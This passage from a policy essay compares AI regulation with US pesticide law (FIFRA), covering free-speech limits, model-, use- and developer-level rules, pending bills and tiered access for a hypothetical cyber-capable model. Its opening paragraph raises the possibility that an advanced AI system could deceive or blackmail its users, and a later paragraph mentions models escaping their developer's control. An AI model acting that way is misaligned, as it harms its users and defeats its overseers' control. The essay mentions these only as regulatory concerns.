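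Agents therefore weaken the ordinary FIFRA rule and strengthen the case for its strictest version. They also limit what any rule on users can achieve. A chemical has no goals, but Ball and Ramakrishnan take seriously the possibility that an advanced system could deceive or blackmail the people using it. Ruiz could not be expected to detect that, so the duty to look for such behaviour has to stay with Harrow, whatever Ruiz has agreed to.

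### Would the First Amendment allow it?

AI rules would face a constitutional question that FIFRA's rules on use rarely raise, because much of what an AI model produces is text, while spraying a field is not speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power over what Americans may say and read. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that letting officials decide which answers a model may give would be clearly worse than treating its output as speech. He now works for NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies.

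The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, extends the argument to the developer's own choices. Its *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* attacks a state law that limits how "companion" chatbots may talk to minors, including a rule against excessive flattery. FIRE claims that selecting training data, tuning a model and filtering its answers are protected expression. If courts agreed, an order telling Harrow how to train its model to refuse requests could violate Harrow's rights as well as its customers'.

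Other lawyers see a mixture. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, told a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) that it would be wrong to treat all AI output as speech or none of it. Mark and Scher divide the question by component:

- **Algorithms.** People write, read and discuss the code that trains a model, so the First Amendment probably protects it.
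- **Weights.** These are long lists of numbers that instruct a machine and that no person reads as an idea. Mark and Scher think they are probably unprotected. They compare them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which a federal appeals court declined to protect in *Bernstein*, a 1999 case about export licences for encryption software.
- **Outputs.** Text that a person produces with a model is probably protected as that person's speech, though the model has no speech rights of its own.

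Mark and Scher conclude that courts would probably uphold an approval system even if some of what it covered were speech, because a licensing process can include procedural safeguards for the developer. They are much less confident about government secrecy rules for AI research, which would face a far stricter test. Their argument on weights is weakly supported, since *Bernstein* never became binding precedent and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

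The government has a stronger legal case for regulating AI agents than chatbots. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* draws on *United States v. O'Brien*, in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a protester who burned his draft card in 1966, because the law punished him for destroying the card and not for his message. The Court held that the government may regulate conduct that also expresses something if it has the constitutional power to act, the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule burdens speech no more than necessary. FIRE cautions against simply protecting chatbots and regulating agents, because one system can switch between talking and acting.

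In Harrow's case, the regulator would have to draw the line between functions. An explanation of how a type of attack works is information, which a book could also contain. An agent that breaks into a server is acting, and the government can forbid that act regardless of any message it conveys. A working attack program falls between the two, since people can read it and computers can run it. The regulator would have the strongest legal case for restricting Harrow from running the attack. But an attacker needs only the program, because anyone who has it can run it on another computer, where Harrow can't see it.

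The First Amendment also affects who pays for harm. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court rejected a suit by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia that called a poisonous species safe. According to FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, one tracker counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, and broad liability would make developers withhold useful advice on subjects such as home repair or health.

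The courts are still working this out. In October 2026 a widow told a federal court that the First Amendment did not protect OpenAI from her claim that ChatGPT had helped a gunman plan the shooting that killed her husband at Florida State University (Capriel 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If OpenAI's defence succeeds, people harmed by a chatbot's advice could have less legal recourse than people harmed by a pesticide, who can still bring design claims after *Durnell*.

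Free-speech protections therefore weaken the precedent for rules on what ordinary users may ask or learn, but much less for rules on agents that act. A rule requiring Harrow to publish its test results and the model's known limits, as a label does, may also survive a free-speech challenge. The AI Now Institute points to a line of cases in which courts have been more lenient toward required disclosures of factual and uncontroversial information, though a statement about whether a model is "safe" is neither factual nor uncontroversial.

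### Regulating models, uses or developers

People who want to regulate models before release stress that some accidents leave no chance to correct the mistake. Mark and Scher observe that the United States created its aviation regulator after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and argue that waiting for a comparable AI accident may mean acting too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan disagree with model-level rules but report another argument for them, that such rules leave users free to adopt AI without paperwork.

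The usual objection concerns how to decide which models are covered. Most proposals use the computing power that went into training, but OpenAI's o1-mini showed that this is a poor measure of ability. The model was far smaller than its parent, o1, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan note that it could beat many leading models at programming. It would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in California's SB 1047. Developers could also dispute what counts as training, for example whether it includes the computing used to produce artificial training data or to restart a failed run.

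Wang and colleagues draw a warning from European crop regulation. The law covered crops altered with recombinant DNA, so some seed producers instead used chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, which could produce similar traits without falling under the rules. FIFRA is harder to evade this way because it defines a pesticide by its purpose, so a company cannot avoid the law by changing the chemistry. An AI law could likewise define restricted functions by what a model can do, however the developer achieved it.

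Wang and colleagues would generally regulate uses of AI. A model poses different dangers when it writes a children's story, a legal brief or a computer program, and the features those uses share, such as the size of the model, reveal little about the dangers. Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers for regulation only if rules on use would not work, the danger is severe and plausible, and the benefits of the trigger outweigh its harms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay also argues for favouring defences close to the harm. Email filters can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it, and checks on the sale of dangerous biological materials work whether or not the buyer consulted an AI model.

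Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that use-level laws can be far more burdensome than they sound. On their reading, Texas's HB 1709 could require a small business to write a risk plan and an impact assessment for posting a job ad on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

Ball and Ramakrishnan base their case for regulating companies on dangers that don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal a secret training method. An employee could sabotage the system that checks for safety problems. Dozens of small models, none of them covered by a threshold, could work together as one powerful system. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company, so "there is no such thing as a safe model per se".

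The suggested threshold of $1 billion a year in AI research spending would not cover a small firm that downloaded a strong open-weight model and trained away its safeguards. FIFRA has no exemption for small firms, so a company with one product needs a registration just as a multinational does.

A hybrid on the FIFRA pattern would give each camp part of what it wants. Advocates of model-level rules would get tests before release and the power to refuse, but only for functions that could cause severe harm. Advocates of use-level rules would get legal duties on the people who cause the harm, though ordinary users would have very few, and the business with the job advertisement would have none. Supporters of entity-level rules would get continuing duties on the largest developers, covering security, staff vetting and unreleased models, which would go well beyond FIFRA's registration of factories.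 The drawback is complexity, because the hybrid needs a competent regulator, certifying body and inspectors.

Congress is considering narrower measures. The FRONTIER Act in the House would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let officials block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

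In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a third version. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to order the block. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

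Anthropic's draft is closer to EPA's emergency suspension than to registration. Under the draft, Harrow could sell its model without approval, and the government would have to prove danger before intervening. A pesticide company, by contrast, has to show that its product meets the standard before selling it. Press accounts of the three bills describe powers over developers and mention no legal duty on users. Under any of the bills as reported, Harrow's private contract might be all that bound Ruiz to her conditions.

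### Who would bear the cost of tiered access

The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay argues that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same model. A flaw in that model could then affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Outside researchers would also lose the close access they need to study safety.

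A government order can cut off access to a model, just as a flaw can. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export controls halted customers' access to two of Anthropic's models from 12 June 2026 until 1 July. A hospital that relied on one of those models for its defences would have needed another supplier within hours.

The essay's objection is strongest against outright bans. If nobody may use AI to find software flaws, determined attackers can train their own tools while defenders go without. Tiered access partly solves this by admitting people like Ruiz, but it does not help a small clinic that cannot afford to hire her or a student who wants to learn her trade. Open models would help both, but Curl and Rozenshtein note that spreading AI more widely can make enforcement harder. Every certificate scheme faces this trade-off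 between access and enforcement.

Pesticide law has one useful idea for small users, an easier certificate for farmers who treat their own land. An AI law could offer something similar to people who test only systems they own, since a provider can often check who controls a website or a network. Ruiz, who works on other people's systems, would need the full version. Every provider should also accept the certificate, so that a two-person firm does not have to qualify separately with each one.

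How the law draws the tiers would matter as much to small users as how it issues certificates. Toh and Jain would leave the lowest tier open to anonymous use, for teaching and general literacy, and reserve the highest for models at or near the frontier. If the boundary moved with the frontier, an attack function would become available to everyone as soon as a better model appeared, even though the attack was just as dangerous. If the boundary stayed fixed, more and more ordinary models would be restricted. EPA ties its restrictions to the hazard and can lift them on petition, which is slower but avoids both problems.

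Any approval system risks regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that drug company fees pay for 65% of the Food and Drug Administration's work, about twice the share that fees cover in EPA's pesticide programme. The drug agency negotiates its fees with the industry every five years and reports back on how it spends the money. An AI regulator would deal with fewer and richer companies than either agency, and might have to recruit its experts from them. Companies are also helping to write the rules. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result, much as pesticide companies pay for their studies.

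Setting the fees by a fixed formula in the statute would remove the bargaining. The essay on chemical regulation recommends another safeguard, which the National Academy of Sciences proposed in its 1983 Red Book report. Scientists who estimate a risk should work separately from the officials who decide whether it is acceptable, so that the officials have to defend the decision as their own. For Harrow's model, one group would publish how often the model completed an attack and under what conditions, and another would explain why the benefit to hospitals justified the risk.

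Dividing the duties has limits, because politicians can also dictate how risk is assessed. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its long-standing assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer. According to the essay, the order cited no new evidence.
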